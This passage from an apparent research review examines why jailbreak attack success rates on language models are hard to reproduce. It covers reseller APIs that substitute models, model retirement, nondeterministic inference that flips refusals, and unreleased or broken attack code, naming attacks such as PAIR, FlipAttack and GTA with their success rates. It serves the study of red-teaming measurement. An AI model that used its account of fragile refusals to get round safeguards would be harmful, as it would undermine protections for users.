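Some of these results probably rest on fewer attempts than the stated 1,000. All seven printed rates for TheBloke's CodeLlama, including the three omitted from the table above, correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 98, which would be very unlikely with 1,000 attempts. Even with 98 attempts per version, the gap between 63% and 19% would have a margin of error of only about 12 points, so compression clearly affected that model.

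### Testing whether a service has changed

Outsiders can test for an unannounced change if someone saved responses from the earlier model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a sample of the service's current responses with a reference sample, which might come from the same service three months ago or from a downloaded copy of the model. The test checks whether both samples could have come from the same source.

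A direct comparison of texts doesn't work, because a model that draws its words at random rarely writes the same response twice. Gao and colleagues instead compare how similar the responses are within each sample and between the samples. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\;y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

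P is the reference and Q is the service today. k counts the positions where two responses to the same prompt have the same token or character, and 𝔼 is an average over pairs of responses. Suppose two reference responses agree at 20 positions on average, two new responses also agree at 20, but an old and a new response agree at only 12. The discrepancy is 20 + 20 − 2 × 12 = 16. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about equal and the discrepancy would be close to zero.

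To judge whether 16 is a lot, the researcher can pool the two samples, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate the discrepancy. Repeating this many times shows how often chance alone produces a value that large. The original discrepancy counts as a detected change if it falls in the top 5% of the recalculated values.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on open-weight models that they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, it typically detected quantisation or watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the wording) 77% of the time. It also detected brief extra training more than half the time, even when the training used computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A change from 32-bit to 16-bit precision was much harder to detect. When they compared entirely different models, the test always found the difference except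 within the Llama family, where it detected the difference between some pairs about 75% of the time.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports audits from the summer of 2024 of nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models. Of 31 endpoints (one company's service for one model), 11 gave responses that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

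The audit means that naming an open-weight model isn't enough if jailbreak researchers used it through a company's service. But a failed test doesn't show the cause. The company may have compressed the model, added a watermark or handled the temperature setting incorrectly.

A test that compares whole distributions of responses can allow for the ordinary variation of an unchanged model. It still misses some alterations, so a changed model can pass. A single failure does not prove a change either, because a laboratory that tested an unchanged service every week at the 5% level would get two or three false alarms a year.

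A test based on a model's responses to Wikipedia passages might detect extra safety training, but it would miss a new filter that acts only on dangerous requests. To find out whether a jailbreak result still applies, a researcher would need several saved responses to each jailbreak prompt.

### When another model may be answering

Rerouting is a particular risk for researchers who buy access through resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs". These unofficial services sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the providers don't offer it, and don't disclose where they send requests. Zhang and colleagues found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of which had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals. They don't treat using a reseller as misconduct, because many researchers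 have no official access.

They examined three of the services closely, with eight models on each. They used LLMmap to identify the model behind each endpoint. This fingerprinting method sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) matched a different model from the one being sold. Another three matched the right model, but their answers were unusually far from that model's.

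In six of the 11 mismatches, the fingerprint matched a cheaper or less capable model than the buyer had requested. For instance, two services that sold GPT-5 appeared to provide GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In four others, it matched a newer or larger model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller has little reason to do that deliberately, so in some of these cases the fingerprinting method may have confused closely related models. The last mismatch was between two DeepSeek models.

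Zhang and colleagues checked the method on six of their own endpoints, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. It wrongly flagged a genuine endpoint 3% of the time and missed a substitute 5% of the time. At the 3% rate, testing 24 genuine endpoints would produce fewer than one false positive on average. But the check covered only three kinds of substitution and did not test GPT-5-mini in place of GPT-5.

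They also ran four jailbreak attacks through the official services and the resellers and scored the responses with the StrongREJECT criteria. The clearest difference was for Gemini 2.5 Flash under FlipAttack, which disguises the text of a request. On JailbreakBench, the average score was 0.90 through Google's official service and about 0.67 through all three resellers. If one team published the lower score and another tried to reproduce it through Google, the second team would find the model much more vulnerable, even though neither had made a mistake.

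Zhang and colleagues also warn that resellers can make an attack look stronger than it is, though the differences in their examples are much smaller in absolute terms. One reseller's score for GPT-5-mini was 0.04, double the official score of 0.02.

The fingerprints of all three resellers matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions still fell from 84% to about 37%. The resellers may have run the right model with different settings or hidden instructions, but the measurements can't establish the cause. So a jailbreak result can be wrong for the named model even if the service passes an identity check.

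Zhang and colleagues also applied Gao and colleagues' test, and the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash depended on the prompts. The test found no difference between Google's service and any of the three resellers on competition mathematics problems, but it found a difference for all three on AdvBench and JailbreakBench. A researcher who checked a reseller only with mathematics problems could have run a jailbreak experiment without knowing about the difference.

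Three services are a small sample, and Zhang and colleagues don't extend these results to the other 14. Four of the 17 resellers had also closed by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote the paper.

### One provider, several levels of access

Official access can also differ between users. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 7, 2026 lists two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for approved users who defend computer systems. The Blue tier gives them general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for work such as analyzing malware and finding security holes. OpenAI says it added GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, which users can call only after setting up Daybreak access.

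Given their purpose, such tiers probably give approved users help that the ordinary service would refuse. If so, an ASR measured in one tier doesn't apply to the other, even if the underlying model is the same. Researchers without approval can't attempt a reproduction. The tiers' model names, daybreak-blue-latest and daybreak-red-latest, also look like aliases, so a paper that gave only these names would not identify the exact version.

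### When the snapshot is gone

OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" once it has announced the model's retirement, and "shutdown" once the model no longer accepts requests through the standard service. On April 22, 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* announced the retirement of a group of older GPT snapshots. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's forum that reproduces an email to customers, gave three to six months' warning of several shutdowns, including one batch on July 23.

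Providers also withdraw undated model names. On May 8, 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would withdraw gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest. It lists both as snapshots, although many users would expect a model named "latest" to change. Readers of a paper that used one of these names may later be unable to tell which version it tested.

Outside researchers can no longer reproduce several results in this area. Killed by OpenAI, an independent tracker, lists gpt-4-0314, gpt-4-1106-preview and gpt-4-0125-preview as shut down. All three are among the ten snapshots that Evertz and colleagues tested in July 2025. Chen and colleagues had also tested gpt-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and found that the AIM jailbreak got answers 78% of the time. They published their prompts and the responses, so anyone can still check how they labelled them, but nobody outside OpenAI can run the prompts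 on that version again.

The official GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini snapshots that Zhang and colleagues compared with the resellers will be withdrawn next. Both date from August 2025 and are due to close on December 11, 2026, according to *Clarification needed*, another thread on OpenAI's forum. The customer who started the thread asked whether the general name gpt-5-mini would keep working after the dated snapshot closed, and which model it would then point to. This matters to researchers because an error message would stop the experiment, but if the name were redirected, the experiment would continue and produce results for a different model.

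Researchers can't reproduce a jailbreak result by testing the provider's recommended replacement for the original model. OpenAI suggests GPT-5.5 to users of the 2025 version of GPT-5, but a jailbreak test on GPT-5.5 would only be a replication because it is a different model.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, less time than many conferences take to review a paper. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full new retirement process, on January 5, 2026, according to *An Update on Our Model Deprecation Commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 followed on June 15. Make, an automation company, warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that all requests to the two models would return an error after that date.

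Anthropic says it retires models to free computing capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that this takes away models researchers need for continuing and comparative work. It has committed to preserving the weights (the model's parameters) for the long term, and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Preserving the weights keeps later reproduction possible in principle. But to reproduce a jailbreak result, outsiders would need to be able to send requests to the preserved model, and Anthropic would have to restore the filters and system prompt that were in place during the original test.

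## Why can an unchanged model answer the same prompt differently?

Even if a provider restored a retired model with its original filters and system prompt, researchers might not get the original responses. Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software draws tokens at random at any temperature above 0. The rest comes from the computer's arithmetic and remains even at temperature 0.

### Random choice by design

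Suppose a model has read a harmful request and gives the first token of its response a 60% probability of being "Sorry" and a 40% probability of being "Sure". At a temperature of 1, the software draws in those proportions, so about four responses in ten start with "Sure" and will probably go on to help. Other temperatures change the odds:

$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Here p_i is the probability of token i at a temperature of 1, and T is the new temperature. The chance of "Sure" falls to 31% at a temperature of 0.5 and to under 2% at 0.1. At 0 the software always picks "Sorry".

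Researchers can try to repeat a random run by fixing the seed, a number that starts the software's random-number generator. The same seed gives the same series of random numbers, but the model produces the same text only if it also computes the same probabilities. If the probability of "Sure" rises from 40% to 41%, a random number that used to select "Sorry" may now select "Sure". Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that a different order of computation can also change the series of random numbers. At temperature 0, the seed has no effect because the model doesn't choose words at random.

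### How rounding can change a response

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Each addition involves rounding, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post by an AI company, uses a simplified format with three significant digits. In that format, the numbers 1230, 4 and 4 have two possible totals:

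- 1230 + 4 is 1234, which rounds to 1230. Adding the other 4 gives 1230 again.
- 4 + 4 is 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240.

The exact total is 1238. Language models often run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which is less precise than three decimal digits, and they add up long lists of numbers for every token.

The order of those additions can depend on other people's requests. A provider's software processes several users' requests together, as a batch, to make full use of the provider's chips. When the batch is small, there may not be enough work for every part of a chip, so the software splits a long sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and then combines the subtotals. The software can leave each sum whole when the batch is large. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the service is.

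A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would give the same responses, but a single user controls only one request in the set. Thinking Machines Lab argues that another common explanation for varying answers, that a chip adds numbers in the unpredictable order in which its parts finish, is incomplete. It quotes a passage from Yuan and colleagues' paper as an example of this explanation. The lab's researchers repeated one matrix multiplication on the same chip 1,000 times and got an identical result every time. They say a language model normally uses no operations whose result depends on which part finishes first.

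The rounding differences are tiny and usually don't affect the output, but they can when two tokens are almost equally probable. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the probability that a model's next word would be "know" was 49.75% in one run, against 43.91% for "have". In another run on the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The software picked the most probable word both times, so its choice changed from "know" to "have".

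The model computes each token from the text before it, so one different word can change everything that follows. If "Sorry" and "Sure" are nearly tied, the model may refuse on one run and answer on another.

### How quickly identical requests diverge

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0. It got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at the next one, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

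In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with 350 ordinary chat requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each request alone, then again in batches of changing size. The two responses typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some pairs matched for all 512. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

These late differences suggest that whether a model refuses varies less than its exact wording does. It is usually clear from the first sentence whether the model will help, and a change at token 103 comes too late to affect that. The change could still affect a judge's verdict if the judge considers the quality of the answer.

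### How often refusals flip

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four open-weight models 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, another public test set. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full help. The table shows the share of requests that got more than one label in the five runs at a given temperature.

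| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Over all 20 runs, between 18% and 28% of requests got more than one label, depending on the model.

The responses varied far more than their labels. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave identical responses in all five runs for only 17.6% of the requests, but the label changed for only 9.2%. Llama 3.1 gave five identical responses for 73.4% of the requests. The judge caused some of the label changes, since it sometimes labeled identical responses differently.

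The word "flip" overstates these results, because one different label in five is enough to count and many of the changes are between refusal and partial help. On average, 24.9% of requests changed label over the 20 runs. The figure falls to 17.8% if partial help counts as help, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal.

Many of the unstable requests were also not very dangerous. In a closer look at Llama 3.1, Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. The model's responses seem to vary mostly when it is unclear whether a request is harmful at all.

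Larsen used only requests without a jailbreak, and the models refused most of them. For each model, the requests it helped with more often also had less stable labels. A jailbreak that brings a model close to the boundary between refusing and helping could therefore produce more flips than the table shows, while one that almost always works could produce fewer.

The batch effect alone is much smaller. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) ran three small models at temperature 0 and varied how the software grouped requests into batches. The automatically scored safety label changed in 0.51% of comparisons. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that received a different label. Correcting for these errors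 lowers the rate to about 0.16%, although the correction depends on one person's reading.

In a larger test of 15 models, which had no manual check, the rate ranged from 0% to 2.39%. Of the flips, 159 were from help to refusal and 81 were from refusal to help, so batching did not generally make the models less safe.

Kadadekar also tested whether batching was the cause. He reran 55 cases that had changed before, and 22 of them changed label with ordinary software. When he switched on a mode that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size, no labels or texts changed. For the one serving program and the models he tested, which had at most 3 billion parameters, this is strong evidence that the order of additions caused the label changes.

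Larsen's rates at temperature 0 are higher, partly because he gave each request five chances to show a difference and used three labels. The models and requests were also different, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

### How much of this reaches the attack success rate

Averaging removes much of the variation. If request i succeeds with probability p_i on any one run, and the requests vary independently, the standard deviation of the ASR from run to run is

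$$\sigma=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Only requests with an uncertain outcome make the overall success rate vary between runs. Suppose a test set has 100 requests, of which 90 always get the same verdict and ten each have a 50% chance of success. The standard deviation of the success rate is 1.6 percentage points, and two runs will differ by more than about 4 points only one time in 20. But if a paper prints one of those ten prompts as its example, a reader who tries it once has a 50% chance of seeing it fail.

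Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, open their study of jailbreak measurement with a prompt that worked on only 5 of 10 attempts, although the attack's reported ASR was 80%. The two figures are compatible, because an attack can succeed on most requests and still produce some unreliable prompts. Failing to reproduce one showcased prompt, or seeing a screenshot of one success, is therefore little evidence about whether a paper's reported average is correct.

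Batching alone has an even smaller effect on an average. At 2.39%, the highest rate in Kadadekar's larger test, about two verdicts in 100 would change. The ASR would move by about 2 points if both changed in the same direction, and would stay the same if they changed in opposite directions.

Mathematics tests also show how much averaging over many problems steadies a model's score. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature 0 in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model (one that writes out long intermediate steps before it answers). Its outputs diverged between set-ups on more than 90% of the 500 problems in one test set, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point. On a harder set of 30 problems, the standard deviation was 9 points.

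The two models without this long reasoning had standard deviations below 2 points, even on the 30 problems. Small differences can grow more during long reasoning, so jailbreak results on reasoning models may vary more than the refusal studies suggest.

Averaging helps less when an attack adapts to the model's responses, as PAIR does. A single changed response can redirect the rest of the search, and the final prompts may differ as a result. Monteuuis and colleagues repeated four attacks with five seeds each. The ASR varied by up to 20 points between seeds in most configurations, and by 50 in one.

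They also generated new responses to finished jailbreak prompts at several temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the attack success rate by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction, and the same attacks did best. They conclude that papers need not report the target model's temperature.

That advice is too relaxed for anyone who wants to reproduce a percentage, and the experiment was probably too small to support it. The main text refers to ten prompts, while an appendix gives 1,000. Ten is more plausible, because the requests came from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 requests. With ten prompts and five seeds, each rate would rest on 50 results, and chance could produce gaps of 16 to 20 points between two typical rates, so the true effect of temperature could be close to zero or large enough to matter.

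Changing the temperature can also raise or lower the probability of success for many requests at once, so a larger test set would not average out the effect as it would random noise.

### Settings that users can no longer choose

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical text on a commercial service. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature 0. The responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers avoided jailbreak prompts because of the provider's terms of service, so the test doesn't show how often refusals would change. Outsiders can't tell whether batching or something else caused the differences.

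Several newer models don't let users set the temperature. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports temperature and two related sampling settings. It has the same notice for Claude Opus 4.7.

In both cases, OpenRouter ignores the settings. According to a developer who had read Anthropic's migration guide and started the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, Anthropic's own service returns an error for any value other than the default. A researcher who requests temperature 0 through OpenRouter gets a normal response instead, and may report a temperature in a paper that the model never used.

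OpenAI has made a similar change. Developers in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* quote an error message that rejects the temperature setting. A table by users in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists reasoning models as generally accepting no sampling settings. GPT-5.2 is an exception when the user turns its reasoning off. But that changes the target, so the results may not apply to the model as most people use it.

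Researchers who can't control the temperature can't remove the deliberate randomness, but they can send each request several times and report how often it succeeds.

### What identical responses cost

Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can get identical responses. The simplest way is to process one request at a time on the same equipment, but this is slow. They can instead use software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab used such software to get 1,000 identical responses to the Feynman prompt.

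In its speed test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with an improved one. The open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang have since adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's version.

The slowdown from deterministic mode is harder to justify for a company that serves many users at once. Gond and colleagues measured SGLang's output with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a repeatable response. It produced 931 tokens a second in ordinary mode and about 415 in deterministic mode, a fall of more than half.

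Their own system, LLM-42, generates text at full speed and then recomputes it in blocks of fixed size. If a token differs, the system resumes from the last match. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and users who don't need identical responses can skip the check. LLM-42 is less suitable for researchers, who usually need every response to be repeatable. *CoRun* (2026), which introduces a competing system, reports that LLM-42 was slower than the ordinary deterministic method when all requests required repeatable responses.

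More precise arithmetic also helps. In the test where more than 90% of responses diverged in BF16, Yuan and colleagues found that only 2.2% did in FP32, a 32-bit format. However, FP32 doubled the memory and time required. Their compromise stores the model in 16 bits and computes in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a less resource-intensive correction for differences between number formats. It adds less than 4% to the response time for small batches, but it doesn't guarantee identical text.

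Doubling the computing time is usually practical for a jailbreak test with a few hundred requests. But a fixed order of additions guarantees a match only on the same type of chip and the same software version, so a second laboratory with different equipment may still get different text. Outsiders testing a closed model also depend on the provider to offer deterministic serving.

Deterministic serving can also make a fragile result look reliable. If "Sure" is only a hundredth of a percentage point more probable than "Sorry" as the first word, a deterministic server at temperature 0 will always start with "Sure", and the jailbreak will appear to work every time. On another chip, it might always fail. Repeated runs at a normal temperature would show that the two outcomes are about equally likely.

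## What is lost when prompts and code are not released?

Even with the right chips and a deterministic server, a second team needs the original prompts and code to rerun an attack. If the original team released neither, the second team has to rebuild the attack from the paper and can compare its result only with the published percentage.

### What each artifact allows

Prompts, responses, verdicts and code each allow different checks, so a team that has only one of them may be unable to run the check it wants.

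| Artifact | What another team can do with it | What it can't do with that alone |
|---|---|---|
| Finished attack prompts | Send them to the same target model again | Attack new requests, or adapt the attack to a new model |
| Saved responses | Score them with another judge, even after the model has closed | Find out whether the model would respond the same way again |
| Verdict on each request | Recalculate the ASR and see which requests succeeded | Tell whether the verdicts were right |
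| Attack code | Run the attack on new requests and new models | Check how the original team scored its responses |

Testing only old prompts on a new model can understate how well an attack works. An attack like PAIR tailors its prompts to one target's refusals. If those prompts fail on a later model, a new search might still find others that work, but a team needs the code to run it.

Saved responses are the only way to check a suspicious verdict once the provider has withdrawn the model. JailbreakBench keeps a public archive of them. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,803 responses there from five attack methods and four models, 940 of which the archive's judge had marked as successes. Anyone who thinks the judge was too lenient can rescore all 1,803 without querying the four models.

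### How many papers come with code

Few archives of this kind exist, but Chu and colleagues counted the official code repositories for papers on jailbreaks, hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads). The papers were dated between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and November 1, 2024. They found repositories for 87% of the 31 papers that introduced a benchmark and 44% of the 382 other papers.

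Nearly two-thirds of those 382 papers are about jailbreaks, so 44% is probably a fair estimate for papers that propose or study attacks. The rate for jailbreak benchmarks was higher, at 75%, but it was the lowest benchmark rate among the three topics.

The true share could be somewhat higher or lower than 44%. Chu and colleagues relied on Papers with Code, which linked papers to their repositories and may have missed some. Teams that published late in 2024 may have released their code afterwards. But the 382 papers came from four curated reading lists, and obscure papers not on such lists may share their code less often.

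Some teams withhold material because others could misuse it. Conference rules are also less strict for ordinary papers than for benchmarks. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reprints the checklist that researchers are asked to fill in for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Under NeurIPS rules, reviewers may not reject a paper simply for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark.

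A link in a paper doesn't guarantee that the code is available. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, links to a public repository, but the code and scripts had not yet been released, and the paper's checklist has "No" under open access to data and code. Chu and colleagues removed empty repositories by hand, so their figure is lower than a count of links alone would have been.

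There seems to be no newer count for jailbreak papers. Fang and colleagues rebuilt attacks from 26 papers, most of them published in 2025, and 19 of those papers (73%) had usable official code. The team chose papers they could rebuild and test, so this figure isn't an estimate for the whole field.

More recent figures from software engineering show little improvement. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) covers three years of ICSE, the field's main conference. Of 177 studies involving language models, 18.6% had a badge for available artifacts, compared with 41.4% of the other 515 papers. The rate for the language model studies was 19% in 2023, 16% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Researchers have to apply for a badge, so some studies without one may still have released their code.

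Artifacts can also disappear after publication. Nine of the 177 studies had links that no longer worked, and two of those nine had the badge for available artifacts.

### Whether the released code runs

Chu and colleagues tested the benchmark repositories by hand. Two doctoral researchers, one senior and one junior, worked separately on a server with four high-end graphics processors. They followed each repository's instructions and tried to run its example script. If the script still didn't work after four hours of setup and debugging, they marked the repository as not runnable. When the two testers got different results, Chu and colleagues kept the better one. The work took more than 220 hours.

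The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

| Topic | Benchmark papers | With a repository | Example script ran | Ran without changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| All | 31 | 27 | 21 | 12 |

The code ran without changes for 39% of the benchmarks, and for 33% of those on jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues later restate this as 61% of repositories needing modifications, which is wrong because the 61% includes papers with no repository or no code. Of the 19 papers it covers, nine had code that ran after changes, four had no repository, three had a repository without code, and three had code that never ran. Half of the 24 repositories that contained code worked as released.

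Even successful runs took about two hours on average from the start of debugging to a finished example, including the script's running time. In a survey by Chu and colleagues, 32 of 42 researchers in the field said they would spend less than two hours finding out whether a repository was usable. Many would presumably give up on code that would eventually have worked.

The most common faults were mismatched software versions and file paths that existed only on the original team's computer. Only 16% of the benchmarks had flawless installation instructions. One repository offered a container, which packages the code with the software it needs. Chu and colleagues found no significant change in runnability over time, but they could have missed a moderate change because they had only 30 dated benchmarks, 16 of them from the same half-year.

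Running an example script is also a weak test, because the script can finish without reproducing the numbers in the paper. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, went further in checking 85 software engineering studies from 2024. Of the 69 that used OpenAI models, 18 seemed at first to have complete artifacts, but only five of those were complete and could be run.

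Of 18 packages that looked complete, 13 were not good enough to use. Researchers ran the other five repeatedly and checked whether the published values fell within the range of the new results. None of the five studies reproduced fully, two seemed to reproduce in part, and three did not. The 13 unusable packages are more informative here than these failures, which don't show that the code was at fault because OpenAI's models may have changed in the meantime.

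### One library update, two repairs

Most of these repositories depend on software libraries, which are packages of code that other people maintain. One is OpenAI's Python library, which sends requests to OpenAI's models. Version 1.0.0 replaced the command for sending a chat request, so scripts written for earlier versions stop with an error if the user installs 1.0.0 or later. A repository can prevent this by pinning the library, which means naming the exact version to install.

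Chu and colleagues found the library in 21 of the 27 benchmark repositories, and six of those had a problem with it. Four used the old command without naming a version. The other two mixed old and new commands, so no single version of the library would run all their code.

The two testers fixed these errors independently and in different ways. One rewrote the commands using OpenAI's migration guide. The other either wrote code that translated the old commands into new ones or altered the library itself. Both repairs worked, but the testers then had two different versions of the same benchmark.

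If both had published results, each could have truthfully said that they used the benchmark, and readers would not have known about the repairs. Chu and colleagues did not compare the scores, so it is less clear whether they would differ. A careful repair might not change the attack success rate, but one that drops the temperature setting or treats failed requests differently could. Chu and colleagues also suggest that different versions of the library can produce different responses to the same prompt, but their evidence is one user's report on the library's web page.

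### What the code contains that the paper leaves out

A paper usually describes the central idea of an attack, which may take up very little of the code. Fang and colleagues counted 18 lines out of 536 for the core of DeepInception, and 218 out of 2,081 for ReNeLLM. The rest of the code loads the requests, calls the models, handles errors, and records and scores the results.

Much of this surrounding code has no effect on the result. Fang and colleagues replaced nearly all of it for DeepInception and came within half a point of the published ASR. But some choices in the code can change the ASR, and many papers don't mention them.

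Without the code, readers may not know how an attack handles unusable outputs, which can change its attack success rate (ASR). Suppose an attack uses a helper model to rewrite 100 requests, 15 of the rewrites are unusable, and the attack succeeds on 68 of the other 85. If the code counts the unusable rewrites as failures, the ASR is 68%. If it excludes them, the ASR is 80%. If it reruns the helper until every rewrite is usable, the ASR will probably also be about 80%. If the paper's only description of this step is "a helper model rewrites each request", readers can't tell which rule was used.

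The instructions to the helper model matter for a similar reason. A paper may summarise them in one sentence, but Fang and colleagues found that official code contained longer descriptions of the helper's role and strict rules for marking where its text begins and ends. Without such markers, the software may treat the helper's comments as part of the attack prompt.

A limit on response length can cut off an answer before it becomes useful. A judge that checks for specific instructions may score the truncated answer as a failure, while one that checks only for refusal phrases would still count it as a success. Message formatting includes whether the attack text goes into the system prompt or the user's message. Researchers who don't choose such settings themselves get their software's defaults, which may differ from those in another team's software. In tests by Beyer and colleagues, removing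 a system prompt lowered the ASR by 30 points.

Defaults can also go out of date. The original code for ABJ, which disguises a request as an analysis task, used a helper model from a provider that was no longer available, so the rebuilt version uses GPT-4o-mini. Because Fang and colleagues could identify the original helper from the code, they were able to record the substitution.

When there is no official code, the AI agents that rebuild the attacks have to guess defaults that the paper doesn't state, and the agent that checks their work can confirm only that a guess doesn't contradict the paper. Readers often get no warning of such gaps. Evertz and colleagues looked for nine common pitfalls, including vague model names, in 72 papers on language models and security. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained.

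### Five attacks rebuilt with and without the code

To measure what official code contributes, Fang and colleagues had their agents rebuild five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper and the original code, which the agents could read but did not run.

Attacks reproduced from the paper alone had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 66.5%, compared with 86.3% when the code was also used and 77.0% in the published results. The table gives the results for each attack. To get the paper-only rates, we took each attack's rate in Fang and colleagues' main comparison and subtracted the gain they report from adding the code.

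| Attack | Published ASR | From the paper alone | With the official code | Gain from the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 100.0% | 51.4% | 100.0% | +48.6 |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% | +34.8 |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% | +10.1 |
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% | +5.3 |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% | +5.2 |

The printed averages are slightly off. The five gains average 20.8 points, while Fang and colleagues report 19.8. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

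Using the official code clearly made the reproduced attacks stronger, but it did not bring them much closer to the published rates. On average, the versions built from the paper alone were 10.5 points too low, and the versions built with code were 9.3 points too high. Fang and colleagues treat the higher rates as evidence that official code improves a reproduction, but a reproduction should match the published rate, so a result that is too high is as much a miss as one that is too low.

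For four of the five attacks, the version built from the paper alone was closer to the published rate than the version built with the code. GTA was a large exception. Across all five attacks, the mean absolute gap was 14.7 points without the code and 10.0 with it. Excluding GTA, the gap was 6.3 points without the code and 12.6 with it.

Fang and colleagues chose some of the five because the rebuilt versions had beaten the published rates by the most. That guarantees a high average in the column with code, so the comparison doesn't show that code makes reproductions worse. The agents' own additions, such as the more persistent retries in SATA-MLM, probably explain part of the excess. Running the original code unchanged would test the published rates better, but this comparison didn't include that.

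If each run had 50 requests, chance could explain all the gains except those for GTA and SATA-MLM. Each rate also seems to come from a single rebuild, and another attempt by the same agents could have produced different code. With the official code and a different planning model, GTA scored 46%, which is below the 51% from the paper alone. With the official code and no planning agent, it scored 94%.

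In the full set of 30, the attacks with official code did only 6.5 points better, relative to their published rates, than those without it. This comparison is less direct because the two groups contain different attacks. Together, the results suggest that an attack rebuilt without official code usually loses some of its strength, and occasionally about half of it.

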